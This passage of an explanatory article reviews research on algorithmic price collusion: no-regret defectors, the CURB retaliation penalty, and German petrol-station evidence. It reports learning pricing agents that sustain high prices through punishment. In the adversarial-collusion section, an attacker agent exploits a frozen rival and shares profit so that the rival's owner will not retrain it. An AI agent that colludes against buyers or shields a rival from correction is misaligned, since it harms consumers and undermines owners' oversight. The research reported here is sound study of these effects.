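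Buyers are worst off when only one rival punishes, by drawing its prices at random, while the others keep charging 1. The punisher can set the probabilities so that the defector earns about 1/N at almost any price and very slightly more just below 1. The average price then reaches (ln N + 1)/N, so no lower limit holds for every equilibrium.

The argument holds even if the agents are not quite in equilibrium. Collina and colleagues assume only that no seller could have earned more by switching to a no-regret strategy, and a small violation of that assumption changes the result little. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the average gain from a best response was 17.5%. If the defector could gain that much over an equal share, the limit for ten sellers would rise only from 0.33 to 0.37.

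### Why the price may stay high anyway

The defector has to keep to its new strategy. A no-regret strategy compares fixed prices against what the rivals actually charged, so it ignores that they might have charged more if it had not undercut them. An agent retrained for long-run profit takes this into account. If the rivals forgive the undercutting, it can return to the old convention, which was at least as profitable. The result therefore applies to an owner who permanently changes the agent's objective.

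The outcome also depends on which seller defects. Collina and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which all sellers but one charge 1 and threaten one another with a price of 0. These sellers ignore the remaining seller, which charges slightly less than 1 and serves the whole market. If that seller switches to a no-regret strategy, it keeps charging the same price, so nothing changes. The example is artificial because the other sellers earn nothing, but the researchers use it to suggest that regulators should not check only the most profitable sellers.

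The most serious limit is that the rivals may be able to form a new equilibrium once they know who has defected. The price can then stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. The rivals charge 1 and punish one another for undercutting, but they let the defector undercut them, so it learns to charge just below 1.

In that equilibrium the defector takes all the profit, so its rivals have little reason to maintain it. With four or more sellers, Collina and colleagues construct another equilibrium, in which one rival sets random prices against the defector and earns a share of the profit, while the rest hold their price at 1. They prove that such equilibria exist, but not that learning agents would reach them.

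### Several defectors

If M sellers switch to no-regret strategies, a different limit applies. Call the average price D. Since costs are zero, the sellers' profits add up to D, so at least one defector earns no more than D/M. Putting D/M in place of 1/N in the steps above gives

D ≤ (D/M) × (1 + ln(M/D)), and therefore D ≤ M/e^(M−1)

Two defectors limit the average price to 0.74, and five limit it to 0.09. These limits hold for any market size and however the other sellers adapt. Because they rest on so few assumptions, they are often weaker than the limit for frozen rivals. With ten sellers, the limit is 0.41 for three defectors when rivals can adapt, but 0.33 for just one defector with an equal share when rivals are frozen.

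Two defectors can leave buyers worse off than one. Suppose the agents drop their price to 0 if one seller undercuts them, but ignore two or more sellers that first undercut in the same round. One defector then brings the price down to 0, but two that switch together trigger no punishment and can keep the average price at 0.74 with suitably chosen no-regret strategies.

### A two-seller market with one no-regret seller

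*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows how a single rival can keep prices high against a no-regret seller. Suppose seller A uses a no-regret algorithm in a two-seller market of the same kind, and seller B draws its price from the same random distribution in every round. B never reacts to A, so it cannot be punishing A.

For example, suppose B chooses every price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If A charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so A settles on that price and earns 0.25 on average. B undercuts A half of the time and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to 0.

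B can do better with a distribution in which the probability that its price exceeds p is 0.37/p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. A then earns about 0.37 whatever it charges in that range. With a slight adjustment, B can make a price just below 1 the best choice for A. B then undercuts that price in 63% of rounds, both sellers earn about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this value, 2/e, by computing B's best distribution for price grids of up to 200 steps. Their proofs guarantee much less, only that a B that prices uniformly at random earns at least about 1% of the monopoly profit. They also prove that the pattern is stable if A's algorithm meets a stricter no-regret condition, meaning that neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm.

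A's reform might therefore reduce the price only from 1 to 0.74. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to calling this outcome collusion, because collusion requires choices by at least two parties. A only does what any good pricing algorithm does when demand is steady. Under this definition, A's owner could avoid a finding of collusion by using a no-regret agent, even if A's customers still paid far more than the competitive price. Hartline accepts that such prices are not competitive and concludes that regulators would have to act against sellers like B as well.

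Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove, however, that prices become competitive if both sellers use mean-based algorithms, a common type of no-regret algorithm that rarely picks a price that has earned clearly less on average than another. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) proves a similar result for mean-based algorithms in markets with other kinds of demand, including the logit demand used by Calvano and colleagues. This second result holds even if the sellers start learning at different times.

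Bichler and colleagues also ran simulations with four common algorithms that their proof does not cover. When two sellers used different algorithms, prices ended close to the Nash price. Prices stayed high only when both sellers used UCB, a method that favours rarely tried actions. Replacing one of two UCB agents with another algorithm might lower prices, but all the agents started untrained, so none had to break an existing convention. Mixing different language models did not consistently lower prices.

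### A training penalty for retaliation

An owner could also leave profit as the main goal and penalise the agent for retaliating. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) do this in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* with a method called CURB. It labels each of the rival's last 500 prices as low if it is below the recent median and high otherwise. It then compares the agent's prices in the rounds after low prices with its prices in the rounds after high ones.

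The measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability across all prices. It is 0 if the agent prices in the same way after both and 1 if the two sets of prices do not overlap. Suppose an agent's prices are as follows:

| Agent's next price | After a high rival price | After a low rival price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
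| 1.51 | 10% | 80% | 70 points |

The distance is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. In every round, CURB subtracts λ times this distance from the agent's profit, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Profit and penalty are both measured in units of a seller's monopoly profit. With λ = 0.5, this agent would lose 35% of the monopoly profit per round.

CURB also adds five invented cases to each agent's training every 100 rounds. In each case, the agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate, which makes undercutting look more profitable.

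Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two sellers, a large enough penalty rules out any equilibrium that relies on the fixed punishments Abreu described. Learning cannot settle on such an equilibrium, because each agent would do better by ignoring what its rival did. The proof doesn't guarantee low prices, since both agents could still charge the monopoly price whatever happened. The invented cases are meant to prevent this, but no proof covers them.

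The proof also requires a larger penalty than any tested in the experiments. The threshold for λ is at least the gap between the highest and lowest profit a seller can earn in one round. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, that gap is about one monopoly profit, but the largest λ tested was 0.5.

In experiments in that market, ordinary Q-learning agents ended with average prices of 1.81 and 1.82 and a profit gain of 0.88 over 20 runs of three million rounds each. With a penalty of λ = 0.2, both prices fell to about 1.47 and the profit gain to 0.003. A penalty of 0.05 had little effect. With three sellers, a penalty of 0.5 brought the profit gain close to zero.

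Both parts of the method were necessary. At λ = 0.2, the penalty without the invented cases reduced collusion only partly, and the invented cases without the penalty did almost nothing. The partial reduction fits the evidence that punishment is not the only thing keeping prices high, but a penalty of 0.2 may also have been too small to remove all the punishment.

Sivachandran and Paleja applied CURB to every agent in the market and reported no test with a single adopter. The effect would probably be weaker with only one. Suppose only A adopts CURB, and B's frozen policy follows the one-round punishment rule. The penalty stops A from punishing B, but A keeps its price high because B would punish a cut. A can charge 1.925 in every round, avoid the penalty and earn as much as before. Only the invented cases would encourage A to undercut, and B's real retaliation would contradict them.

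If B keeps learning, it may end the convention. B's best reply to a constant price of 1.925 is to undercut it, which would cost A about 40% of its profit. A's agent would then have a reason to lower its own price. One-sided adoption might therefore help buyers, but it would first make A easy to exploit.

### An agent built to exploit its rival

In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) trained two similar Q-learning agents against each other, froze one, and replaced the other with an attacker, a program designed to exploit the frozen agent. Unlike opponent shaping, this attack works on a partner that has stopped learning.

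The attacker tries different prices and records how the rival responds to each pair of prices. Once it has seen every pair it can reach, it calculates the repeating sequence of prices that earns it the most. Finding the best sequence took at most 1,451 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning agents need to form a convention.

The researchers tested three Q-learning agents from earlier studies, each in a market with its own kind of demand and zero costs. They gave the attacker one of two goals, to maximise its own profit or to maximise the average profit of both sellers:

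| Rival agent from | Selfish attacker: rival's profit | Selfish attacker: its own profit | Attacker that maximises average profit: each seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Klein | 0 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.255 |

One agent changed the outcome, but mostly in how the sellers divided the profit. In Klein's market, two sellers can earn at most 0.25 together, so an attacker that earns 0.243 must be charging close to the monopoly price. Its customers therefore gained nothing from the rival's defeat.

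The second goal takes into account that a rival's owner would probably retrain the agent or switch it off if its profit collapsed. The attacker may therefore keep its advantage for longer by sharing profit with the rival. Rocher and colleagues call this adversarial collusion, and it raised both sellers' profits above the competitive level in all three markets. The University of Oxford (2023) warns that stronger algorithms can manipulate weaker ones in this way and raise prices for everyone.

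These comparisons start from competitive prices, so it is unclear whether buyers would have paid more or less if the two original agents had stayed together. But buyers may benefit if the rival retrains in response. When Rocher and colleagues let the rival retrain, it recovered its profit. When the two sides took turns retraining and attacking, profits slowly fell overall, probably because prices fell too.

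### Petrol stations with and without pricing software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides field evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software came out.

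A station might adopt the software because of local conditions that also affect its margins. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions in any one town.

An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors reports that adopting the software raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors. In two-station markets, margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted it but did not change on average when only one did.

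One station without the software was apparently enough to prevent the increase in margins. But this is weak evidence that retraining one program would bring margins back down. In a market with one adopter, two pricing programs never had the chance to form a convention. Retraining starts after they have formed one, when the other station's program may already have learned to charge high prices and punish price cuts.

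The comparison is also inexact because a station that hasn't adopted the software may leave its prices to a person or a simple rule, whereas a retrained agent is still a learning program and may settle into a new convention. The price data also don't show how the software works. If both stations bought it from the same supplier, an update could change both stations' pricing at once.

A closer test would use two-station markets where margins had already risen and one station then dropped the software or changed supplier while its rival kept the old program. If margins then fell and stayed low, that would be field evidence that changing one agent can be enough.
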